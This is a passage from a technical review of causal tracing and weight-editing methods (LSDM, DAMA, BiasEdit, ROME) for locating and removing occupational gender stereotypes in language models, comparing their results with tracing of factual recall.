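| Noise on the occupation | The identity of the occupation, its gender association and the fact that the subject is a person | Lower layers at the occupation, which are closest to the damage |
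| Noise on every token | All of the above, plus the verb and "because" | The final token, where a clean activation also restores the expectation of a pronoun |
| Swap of two occupations | Only the differences between the two occupations | Sites that process those differences, including ones unrelated to gender |

By this reasoning, adding noise to every token should have helped Cai and colleagues find MLP effects at the final token, but they reported none in GPT-J. Limisiewicz and colleagues found such effects in LLaMA, using noise that favors the final token less. The choice of noise therefore probably doesn't explain this particular difference. The models may differ, or GPT-J may have an effect too weak to see on a heat map with a much stronger peak elsewhere.

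Corrupting prompts with noise rather than token swaps can change which layers appear important, though the best evidence comes from prompts about facts rather than pronouns. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they restored five MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

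They don't conclude that noise always exaggerates. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps produced the sharper peak.

The first three layers also had large effects in these experiments. Zhang and Nanda set them aside because the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. The main MLP peak in the gender trace of GPT-2 XL is also in the lower layers. With ten-layer windows, every result assigned to layers 0–4 includes the first MLP layer. Part of the peak could therefore reflect a layer that is necessary for almost any prediction about "nurse".

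Zhang and Nanda also investigated why noise and swaps give different results. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the answer to the end of the sentence. On intact prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention almost evenly between the names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other.

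The researchers then restored the heads that normally direct the name movers. This brought back the whole preference for the right name after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted the name movers in a way that restoring those heads didn't fix.

Something similar could happen with occupations. If noise on "nurse" disrupts the attention heads that read from that position, restoring an MLP output at "nurse" will recover less than it should. Restoring one at "because" won't have this problem, since the information no longer has to pass through those heads. Noise would then make LLaMA's upper region look more important relative to its lower one. This is speculative, but a swap experiment on LLaMA could test it.

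The choice of which token to damage also matters. When Zhang and Nanda damaged the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. They suggest that damaging different words traces different information. If so, adding noise to "nurse" and adding it to the whole sentence may produce different maps without either being wrong.

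### What the scores count as recovery

Suppose the clean run gives "he" a probability of 0.1 and "she" 0.4, and noise changes both to 0.2. The table shows four scores for each of three possible restorations, all with invented numbers.

| Restored site | P(he) | P(she) | Absolute gap recovered | Signed gap recovered | Logit difference recovered | Is "she" ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 100% | −100% | −100% | No |
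| B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 33% | 33% | 37% | Yes |
| C | 0.19 | 0.21 | 7% | 7% | 7% | Yes |

Restoring site A reverses the model's preference, yet site A gets a perfect score on the absolute gap that Cai and colleagues use, because the clean gap is |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.3 and the restored gap is |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.3. The signed gap and the logit difference both move in the wrong direction.

The order of the pronouns also shows that site A fails, but it can't distinguish B from C, even though B recovers about five times as much as C.

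The regression that Limisiewicz and colleagues use also handles site A correctly. For example, "nurse" has a stereotypical rating of −0.9 and "lifeguard" has a rating of 0.6. If their clean gaps are −0.3 and 0.3, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If a site reverses both preferences, the slope becomes −0.4. However, a regression needs many occupations and can't evaluate a single prompt.

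A complete reversal like A is probably rare, but the absolute gap can also mislead in more ordinary cases, especially with noise on every token. For example, the damaged model might no longer predict a pronoun, giving "he" a probability of 0.02 and "she" 0.01. Restoring a site at "because" might then raise these to 0.20 and 0.10 by making pronouns likely again, without restoring any information about nurses. The absolute gap grows from 0.01 to 0.10. With a clean gap of 0.30, that counts as a 31% recovery, even though the model still gives "he" the higher probability.

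Switching to the signed gap would fix this for "nurse" but not for "mechanic". If the clean run favours "he" by 0.30, the site's recovery is also 31% under the signed gap. That would be a serious problem with the occupations that Cai and colleagues used, about 90% of which count as male. The logit difference avoids this problem. "He" is twice as likely as "she" both before and after the restoration, so the recovery is zero.

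This doesn't explain the lower-layer peak at the occupation, since restoring an MLP output at "nurse" doesn't repair "because", but it is a reason to interpret effects at the final token more carefully.

The score can also shift the apparent importance of a position. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects across layers in GPT-2 XL and compared the last token of the subject with its middle tokens. These are the ratios:

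| Damage | Probability of the right answer | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means the last token has the larger total effect. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger effect. The two noise-based gender traces use probabilities, so they may overstate the last token's role for occupations with several tokens, such as "skincare specialist", but not for "lawyer".

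Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. If damage has already reduced the answer's probability to 0.03, no restoration can reduce it by more than 0.03. In their swap experiments, the method therefore missed an attention head that noticeably hurts performance. A signed gap between the two pronouns' probabilities has less of this problem because it can fall below zero, but it also shrinks when both pronouns become unlikely.

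### Ten layers at a time

Because a ten-layer window covers 36% of GPT-J but only 21% of GPT-2 XL, the map of GPT-J is coarser.

Each layer's result comes from a window that also includes the four layers below it and the five above it. If only layer 5 mattered, it would raise the results for layers 0 to 9, because all ten of those windows contain it. The map would then show a broad effect across the first third of GPT-J.

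The two regions in LLaMA 7B would be hard to recognise on such a map because together they would cover 27 of the model's 32 layers. Windows that include at least one of layers 0–5 are centred on layers 0–9, and those that include at least one of layers 18–25 are centred on layers 13–29.

Windows can also make a peak higher. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several layers together with the sum of their separate effects, again using facts in GPT-2 XL. When they corrupted the prompts with noise and measured the effect in probabilities, the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

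They suggest two explanations. A window of clean MLP outputs may block corrupted information that would otherwise pass through those layers, in which case using a window mostly inflates the result. Or the layers may perform part of the computation together, so that restoring a window shows a real effect that can't be detected by restoring one layer at a time. Either way, the height of the peak in GPT-J isn't comparable with an effect from one layer of LLaMA.

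### Templates, datasets and fine-tuning

A site is of limited interest if it moves whenever the prompt changes or the model is trained a little further. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) tested whether sites move in this way in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama 2.

One study of Llama 2 examined edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. The model has about 1.6 million edges, so the researchers used edge attribution patching, which relies on the same kind of gradient estimate that Prakash and Lee used for attention heads. These estimates are less reliable than patching itself. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) calls them a first-order approximation and cites evidence that they can be systematically biased.

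For gender, Chandna and colleagues put 320 occupation words into two templates:

- "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded"
- "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised"

They corrupted the prompts by replacing the occupation with "broadcaster", for which the models' predictions were most gender-neutral. The score was the total probability of male words, or of female words, among the ten most likely next tokens.

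The most important edges for gender overlapped substantially between the scolding and praising templates. But the nationality prompts "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" had very few important edges in common, although they mean almost the same thing.

This is encouraging for gender, but two templates with the same grammar are a lenient test, and the study has no second dataset for gender. The table of traces provides some indirect evidence here, since the lower-layer effect at the occupation appears in both model-generated sentences and fixed templates.

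Later papers cite Chandna and colleagues' study as evidence of instability. Trinley and colleagues describe the bias circuits as highly unstable, and *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), a study of "us versus them" bias, mentions that demographic and gender bias can shift with fine-tuning. But Chandna and colleagues present fine-tuning results only for nationality prompts.

In those experiments, the researchers trained the models further on either positive statements about every country or the works of Shakespeare. Both noticeably changed the set of important edges. The Shakespeare result is more troubling because they report that this training left the bias unchanged, so the same behaviour apparently came to depend on different edges. If that also happens with gender, a trace of a model may not apply to a fine-tuned version of it, even if both continue "The nurse laughed because"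 with "she".

The layers that Chandna and colleagues identify only partly match the traces. For Llama 2, they list layers 0–11 and 30–31, combining gender and nationality. The lower group includes the layers that matter at the occupation in the other studies. (They write that every listed layer contains more than 20% of the important edges, which is impossible for 14 layers, even if each edge counts towards both of the layers it connects.)

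The highest-scoring gender edge in Llama 2 runs from the last MLP layer to the output. Yet when Prakash and Lee replaced that layer and the ten or so below it at the final token of their prompts, the pronouns never changed order in Llama 2 7B. The way edges are scored probably explains this. An edge that makes both "him" and "her" more likely will raise the total probability of male words without changing which pronoun is more likely. Edge attribution patching also ignores the sign of an effect, so an edge that reduces the stereotype can rank as highly as one that increases it.

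A high rank didn't guarantee a large effect on gender bias either. When the researchers corrupted the top edges together, these were the results for the two gender templates:

| Model | Edges corrupted | Share of all edges | Reduction in gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 400 | 1.2% | 20–22% |
| GPT-2 large | 1,000 | 0.12% | 1–3% |
| Llama 2 | 3,000 | 0.19% | 25–29% |

In GPT-2 large, the top thousand edges made almost no difference. In Llama 2, corrupting the top edges also reduced performance on grammar and on recognising names by about 4–7%. Some of these edges evidently have functions unrelated to gender, like the first MLP layer of GPT-2.

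Instability of this kind is common in research on circuits, which are sets of edges that together produce a behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates activate distinct circuits, and that a popular method finds different circuits even in new samples of the same kind of prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing how the method combined scores and patched edges produced circuits with very little overlap in a Llama model. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit, was 0.086. At that similarity, two circuits of 1,000 edges each would share about 158.

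Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the model works differently on each set of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits found with one group of inputs also worked on other groups. In the four larger models, circuits found with a gradient-based method kept 73–107% of their accuracy on the other groups. This is weak evidence that the circuits generalize, because they achieved only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy on their own inputs and so had little accuracy to lose.

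Two circuits can also share few edges and still involve the same layers. These results therefore cast more doubt on claims about particular connections or attention heads than on the claim that lower MLP layers matter at the occupation token. They also cast more doubt on exact boundaries, such as a region ending at layer 25 instead of layer 27, than on that broader claim.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

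No published trace appears to give MLP layers and token positions for occupation words in a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest models in the table, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, are from 2024.

Yan and colleagues come closest with Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 Alibaba model whose MLP neurons they searched the same way as those of the GPT-2 models. Changing at most 2.5% of the neurons multiplied the ratio of the two pronouns by about 61 billion on average, while the best of 1,000 random selections had an effect of 2.15. They don't report which layers the neurons were in.

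Trinley and colleagues tested several models, including two OLMo 2 models from 2025, on prompts that state a person's pronoun. To find a part of the residual stream that carries the occupation's stereotype, they trained a method to swap that part between prompts and checked whether the pronoun changed accordingly. The best layer was 8 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, a quarter of the way up in both. The swaps worked in 74% and 84% of cases, respectively.

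For OLMo 2 1B, one of the 2025 models, their tables give the best layer as 2 in one place and 6 in another. Even if the tables agreed, they would locate the stereotype only in the residual stream, not in a particular MLP layer. A stereotype present at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 is consistent with lower MLP layers having added it, but attention could also have contributed.

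## Whether editing the traced layers confirms them

Causal tracing changes a model's activations but not its weights. If the weights of the lower MLP layers attach a female association to "nurse", editing those weights should weaken the preference for "she". The same kind of edit should weaken it less in layers where tracing showed no effect. The second prediction matters more, because an edit that would work in any layer is no evidence that the association is located in particular ones.

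Cai et al. and Limisiewicz et al. each based an edit on their own trace. Both edits rewrite the second matrix of an MLP layer, treating it as a lookup table in which the input vector is the key and the output vector is the value.

### LSDM: keys from the occupation

In LSDM (Least Square Debias Method), Cai and colleagues take the key at the last occupation token. For each of their 5,980 generated sentences, they use optimisation to find an output at that token that would make "he" and "she" equally likely at the end of the sentence. The combined probability of the two pronouns and the probabilities of all other words should stay the same. They then calculate the change Δ to the matrix that comes closest to producing these balanced outputs while disturbing ordinary text as little as possible:

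Δ = (V − W·E) · Eᵀ · (E·Eᵀ + P·Pᵀ)⁻¹

W is the original matrix, E contains the occupation keys, and V contains the balanced outputs. P contains keys for ordinary text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia. The first factor is the difference between the outputs they want for the occupations and the matrix's current outputs. The last factor makes the change smaller along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

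LSDM edits six layers in sequence. To test the trace, Cai and colleagues applied it at three depths and measured the average absolute gender gap on the professions prompts, here in percentage points:

| Model | Unedited | Lower layers | Middle layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.38 | 7.48 (layers 3–8) | 12.80 (13–18) | 23.13 (21–26) |
| LLaMA 7B | 23.96 | 5.69 (3–8) | 12.31 (13–18) | 18.04 (25–30) |
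| LLaMA 13B | 25.50 | 9.80 (3–8) | 10.57 (17–22) | 13.54 (33–38) |

They regard this as proof of the tracing result. The edits rank in the order the trace predicts, and in GPT-J the lower edit removes 68% of the gap while the upper edit removes 1%. But the middle edit removes almost half of the gap in both smaller models, although neither trace singled out the middle layers at the occupation. In LLaMA 13B, the middle edit removes nearly as much of the gap as the lower one, and even the upper edit removes 47%.

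Some of the lower edit's advantage in LLaMA 7B comes from making pronouns less likely. The combined probability of "he" and "she" fell from 32% to 23% after the lower edit but hardly changed after the middle one. Dividing the average gap by the average combined probability roughly corrects for this. This ratio is 75% for the unedited model and 24%, 38% and 60% after the lower, middle and upper edits, so the lower edit still reduces the gap most and the upper edit least.

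More seriously, this order would be likely even if the trace were wrong. LSDM takes its keys and calculates its balanced outputs at the occupation token at every depth. A change to the vector at "nurse" can affect the pronoun only if attention in a later layer carries it to "because". An edit that ends at layer 8 of GPT-J (counting from zero) leaves 19 layers where this can happen. An edit that ends at layer 18 leaves nine, and one that ends at layer 26 leaves one. By layer 26, attention has probably already copied most of the information from "nurse" that the model uses to predict the pronoun.

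The comparison therefore doesn't test the upper MLP layers at the final token, where tracing LLaMA revealed a second region. LSDM never specifies a different output at "because", and the P term discourages changes there because the word is common in Wikipedia text. A fair test of the upper layers would require calculating their keys and balanced outputs at the final token.

The upper edits also have side effects. Cai and colleagues also tested them on WinoGender and WinoBias, whose sentences mention people by occupation and then refer to one of them with a pronoun. In GPT-J, the upper edit raised the average gap from 12.3 to 21.0 points on WinoGender and from 19.9 to 28.1 on WinoBias. An edit at an irrelevant site should have left the gap roughly unchanged. Perhaps the optimisation needed extreme outputs to influence the pronoun through a single layer of attention, which distorted the matrix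 for other inputs.

### DAMA: keys from the final token

In DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), Limisiewicz and colleagues take the key at the final token. For each prompt, they use optimisation to find three outputs of the MLP layer at "because": one that would make the model predict "he", one for "she" and one for "they". A statistical method called partial least squares then finds the directions in the layer's actual outputs that correlate most strongly with these gendered targets. DAMA deletes those directions by multiplying the second matrix by a projection:

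W(new) = (I − P_c) · W

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and P_c picks out the gendered directions. In LLaMA 7B, the edit removes 256 of the 4,096 dimensions from the output of each MLP layer from 21 to 29, whatever the layer's input.

The researchers compared DAMA with two other methods, MEMIT and LoRA, on the same number of MLP layers, which they again selected by causal tracing. MEMIT rewrites many facts at once, and LSDM derives from it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small correction to each matrix. The researchers used both methods to train the model to predict a randomly chosen pronoun after each stereotypical prompt. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

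| LLaMA 7B | Stereotypical slope | Definitional slope | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.235 | 0.320 | 26.1 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 28.9 |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 26.1 |
| LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | 51.1 |

DAMA completely removes the stereotypical slope for occupations that the researchers held out of the edit. But it also removes 88% of the definitional slope, although the researchers chose these layers partly because the layers seemed to convey less definitional gender. They also excluded every word with a clear definitional gender from the data for the edit. If the mid-upper layers handled stereotypes and definitions separately, the edit should have preserved the gender of words like "king". Both slopes also fell in the three larger LLaMA models, the stereotypical one by 26% to 60% and the definitional one by 21% to 50%.

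A few example prompts show another reason both slopes fall. After "The nurse laughed because", DAMA lowers "she" from 39% to 5% but raises "he" only from 4% to 5%. After "The boy stayed up because", "he" drops from 54% to 9%, and "she" is not among the five most likely tokens before or after the edit. The edited model is less likely to continue with a pronoun at all, which shrinks both slopes even if the model still encodes that a boy is male.

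Using edits to judge a location is risky because the result depends on the editing method. MEMIT removed only 11% of the stereotypical slope, so someone who had tried it alone might have concluded that the trace was wrong, whereas with DAMA alone they might have concluded that it was right. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that MEMIT changes the particular keys in its training set and so doesn't generalise to new occupations. LoRA separated stereotypical from definitional gender better than DAMA, removing 39% of the stereotypical slope and only 18% of the definitional one, but it made the model's general predictions much worse.

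LSDM was tested at three depths, but the DAMA researchers always started editing from the same mid-upper layer. They varied how many layers to edit and how many dimensions to remove. Their results therefore don't show that the edit would have failed in layers 0–5 or in the middle of the model.

### Sparing definitional gender

*Dual Debiasing* addresses the damage to words like "king" with 2DAMA, the edit that spares the few dimensions in each layer that are mainly definitional. The table compares 2DAMA with the same edit without this protection. Both edits are applied to nine mid-upper layers of the two smaller models and twelve of Llama 2 13B.

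| Model | Edit | Stereotypical slope | Definitional slope | Definitional divided by stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 |
| | Unprotected | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| | Unprotected | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
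| | Unprotected | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

2DAMA keeps between 60% and 64% of the definitional slope, which Limisiewicz and colleagues count as a success, but it also keeps about half of the stereotypical slope. A weaker edit would preserve more of both, so the ratio in the last column is more informative than either slope. Protection improves that ratio slightly in Llama 2 13B, makes almost no difference in Llama 2 7B and worsens it in Llama 3 8B.

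This agrees with the heavy overlap between the two signals in these layers. Editing the mid-upper MLP layers can reduce the stereotype, but none of these edits isolates it there.

### Edits at two depths of the same model

Researchers have tested both LSDM and DAMA on LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. In the 7B model, LSDM reduced the gender gap by 76% by editing layers 3–8, and DAMA brought the stereotypical slope to about zero by editing layers 21–29. Both results would be expected if the two sets of layers lie on a single path, since interrupting it at either end would be enough to reduce the bias. On such a path, lower MLP layers would add information to "nurse", attention would carry it to "because", and upper MLP layers would turn it into a preference for "she".

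The two results would be harder to explain if the sites contributed independently. If each site supplied half of the preference, removing one contribution would leave the other half intact, and neither edit could reduce the preference by much more than 50%. The results for LLaMA 13B are weaker evidence against independence, because LSDM reduced the gap by 62% but DAMA reduced the stereotypical slope by only 45%.

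This argument assumes that an edit only removes what its layers contribute, which isn't true of LSDM. Its balanced outputs are the ones that make the final prediction even, so they can include a male signal that cancels a female one from elsewhere in the model. DAMA is better evidence because its projection deletes directions and can't add a signal to the edited layer's output. But DAMA also makes pronouns rarer, which reduces the slope without blocking any path that carries gender information.

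LSDM also removed about half of the gap in LLaMA 7B by editing layers 13–18 with keys from the occupation, although the trace found its best fit at that position in layers 0–5. An edit can evidently override an association that earlier layers have already produced. Success at the two traced sites is therefore weaker evidence for the trace, since editing a third site also worked reasonably well.

The way the edits generalise fits the single-path account slightly better. Cai and colleagues tested ten neutral occupation words left out of LSDM, and the gap fell by about a third, compared with 68% and 76% for the edited occupations in GPT-J and LLaMA 7B. DAMA, which takes its keys at "because", removed the whole slope for held-out occupations, as its designers had hoped when they chose that position. However, the two studies used different scores and words, and MEMIT generalised badly in the mid-upper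 layers too.

Neither study reports applying LSDM to layers 3–8 and then repeating the causal trace, which would test the single path directly. If the upper region at "because" depends on the lower one at "nurse", the edit should remove most of the upper region's stereotypical slope. If the slope remains, the upper layers must be getting the gender by another route.

### Edits that don't match the trace

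Two other studies also edited layers after tracing or patching a model, with results that fit the traced locations less well.

Bias tracing by Xu and colleagues pointed to the lower MLP layers of GPT-2 medium, but they found that editing upper layers did less damage. Their method, BiasEdit, trains small editor networks to change the second MLP matrix so that the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a StereoSet sentence become equally likely. A second training objective is to preserve the probability of a meaningless version, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys".

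Researchers edited various combinations of the first three and last three layers in four models. Editing the first layers weakened the models' preference for meaningful sentences over meaningless ones more than editing the last layers did, especially in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The best overall results came from editing the last three layers of GPT-2 medium and Mistral, the last two of Llama 3, and the second-to-last of Gemma 2B. Llama 3 went from preferring the stereotype in 72% of gender sentences to 49%, where 50% is ideal, but its preference for meaningful sentences fell by 13 percentage points.

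The comparison measures side effects, so it is not evidence against the trace. An edit to the first layer changes the input to every layer above it, so it can disturb much more of the model than an edit near the output. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The edits to the first three layers (0–2) also missed the peak of the trace, which was at layer 5.

BiasEdit's success in editing the last layers doesn't show that the stereotype is located there either. Any layer close enough to the output can adjust the probabilities of "soft" and "determined" after the earlier layers have run. Editing the last layers also doesn't always help, since DAMA worked worse when it included the last two layers of LLaMA 7B.

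Prakash and Lee fine-tuned either the lower MLP layers that their swaps had identified, layers 1 to 4, or the 100 attention heads that most often ranked highly in their search. (The number of trained MLP weights corresponds to five layers, so the range may have been 0 to 4.) The training data was 18,380 sentences in which gender words were replaced with their opposites, such as "She had no passion about anything" in place of "He had no passion about anything". The table gives the share of professions prompts on which each model prefers the stereotypical pronoun.

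| Model | Unedited | Lower MLP layers trained | Attention heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 68% | 69% |

Swapping MLP outputs in layers 1–5 reversed the pronouns about equally often in Llama 3 and Mistral, but training nearly the same layers had almost no effect on Llama 3 and a large effect on Mistral. Unless the swaps were misleading, the two training effects can't both reflect how important these layers are for the stereotype.

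The most likely explanation is that the training was too weak or too indirect for Llama 3. The training sentences teach the model that "he" and "she" are interchangeable in general and need not mention nurses. The score is also binary, so training could have halved the model's preference for "she" after "nurse" without changing the result. Prakash and Lee say that fine-tuning on a small dataset may not be the best approach and mainly helps to build intuition. They also didn't train other MLP layers or randomly chosen heads for comparison, so the successes in Mistral and Llama 3 can't show that training the selected components works better than training others.

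### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

All of these studies assume that the place where information has its largest effect is also a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no connection between where a fact has its largest effect and where editing it works best.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one, they measured the causal tracing effect at different MLP layers, restoring five layers at a time. They then edited each fact at single layers between the first and the last, for example to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Their editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had designed for the layers that their traces identified. The score for each edit was the increase in the new answer's probability as a share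 of the largest possible increase:

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If tracing finds the right layer to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change there. The correlation was −0.13, so they were very slightly harder to change. At most other layers, it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the success of an edit:

| Information used for the prediction | Share of variance explained |
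|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once one knows which layer was edited, the trace of that particular fact adds 0.1 percentage points.

One objection to this result is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation in edit success for the trace to explain.

Further experiments by Hase and colleagues partly answer this. They tried four editing methods and five versions of the task, including one that reduces the probability of the true answer and is therefore closer to removing a stereotype. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, although over 40% was left to explain. The largest gain was in a task designed to imitate causal tracing, where the edit had to recover the right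 answer from a noisy prompt.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a representation carries the information during a run, which is a different question from where an edit will work. They therefore don't conclude that tracing is wrong. A model can carry a fact through layer 16 and still change its answer when someone edits layer 6, because the new signal overrides the old one. They also credit tracing with identifying the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. If the same holds for gender, edits would be a somewhat better guide to the token position than to the exact layer.

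Hase and colleagues studied traces of individual facts, whereas LSDM and DAMA chose layers from traces averaged over many occupations. An average trace could still point to a good range of layers even if the trace for one occupation, such as "nurse", couldn't predict how well an edit works for that occupation. None of the gender-editing studies described here compares traces with editing success for each occupation. Hase and colleagues also caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, and a stereotype that applies to many occupations is quite different from a single fact, such as where a university is located.

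Wang and Veitch (2025) took the argument further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which examined truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B. An earlier method had used classifiers to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Shifting the activations of those heads made the model's answers more truthful. This simple edit worked far better on the selected heads than on random ones, which looks like good evidence that the method had found the right location.

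Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple edit with an optimised one, trained to make truthful answers more likely but restricted to the chosen heads. Training the selected heads now worked about as well as training all the heads, but so did training many random sets of 16. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour.

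The differences LSDM found between depths could also come from its editing method. It uses the same method at every depth, and that method suits sites near the start of the path from "nurse" to "because". An edit better suited to each depth might remove the differences, much as DAMA succeeded in layers where MEMIT had done almost nothing.

One result suggests that the problem may be smaller for gender. In the truthfulness experiments, the selected heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote. The gender gap is also a score based on fixed words, so an optimised edit at the traced MLP layers might still do somewhat better than one at random layers. Testing this would require editing random sets of MLP layers as well, with equal effort at every site.

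## How the sites compare with those found for facts

Causal tracing began in research on gender bias, but the noise-based traces of occupations use a version developed for facts, and much of their interpretation also comes from research on facts. If a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" in the same way that it completes "The nurse laughed because" with "she", then the stereotype is just another thing the model has learned about nurses. Both kinds of trace identify MLP layers at the last token of the subject, but in GPT-2 XL these are middle layers for facts and lower layers for gender. This difference may be due to gender itself or to the words and sentences that the researchers chose.

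### A trace of 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL using 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly. They had it continue templates about a subject, kept the texts in which it generated the correct answer before any other capitalised word, and cut each text off just before the answer. They then added noise only to the subject's name, using ten noise samples per text.

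On average, the correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. These are the largest average effects of restoring each component:

| Restored activations | Position | Layer | Average effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
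| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | Centred on 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | Not stated | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Final token | Centred on 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The paper's appendix implies a smaller effect for the residual stream, of about 6.5 points. Layer 15 is about a third of the way up the model's 48 layers, and the MLP window covers layers 13 to 22.

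At the subject, MLP outputs have about four times the effect of attention outputs. From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers recall a subject's properties and attention copies them to the final token. Cai and colleagues later adapted this account to gender. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact.

The best site varies considerably from fact to fact. Choosing the best ten-layer MLP window for each text, at any position, raises the average recovery from 35% to 81% of the total effect. Part of that increase is due to chance, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. But in some traces, the last token of the subject is clearly not the one that matters most. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" hardly matters. Similarly,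 "skincare" might well matter more than "specialist" in "skincare specialist".

GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX produced similar maps, except that attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because these models have fewer layers in which to process the name, so the processing has to be more concentrated.

### Enrichment, relation and extraction

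Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not how information moves between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied that movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each. They describe three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** Lower MLP layers add many attributes to the vector at the last subject token. The researchers converted this vector into words and counted how many of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly half. In GPT-2 XL, setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero reduced it by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention.
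2. **Relation.** The final token gathers information from the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by". Blocking this attention lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%.
3. **Extraction.** In higher layers, attention at the final token draws the right attribute from the subject. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

When attention extracts a fact, it does more than copy the answer from the subject's vector. In GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector just before attention moved it to first place. In 30% of these cases (39% in GPT-J), an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. If gender works the same way, the female association at "nurse" may be quite faint, and the attention weights may hold some of the link between "nurse" and "she". Cai and colleagues describe a simpler process,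 in which attention picks up a bias that the MLP layers have already produced.

Upper MLP layers at the final token evidently help with some facts as well as with gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues found such a region for gender in LLaMA 7B, and it has no counterpart among the peaks that Meng and colleagues report for facts. But when Geva and colleagues examined individual outputs at the final token of GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked first in an attention output for 68.2% of facts and in an MLP output for 31.3%. In about a tenth of the MLP cases, the answer did not rank first in any attention output.

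### Revisions from 2025 and 2026

Later research has confirmed the two factual sites in some models and found them in different places in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in all four models it traces. The sites are the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token and attention in the upper layers where the model predicts the answer.

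In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. Early MLP layers had large effects in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more at the last subject token. Setting the outputs of those attention layers to zero supported this result, but freezing them at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect. None of the occupation traces used a Qwen model, so the site they share with facts may be typical of only some model families.

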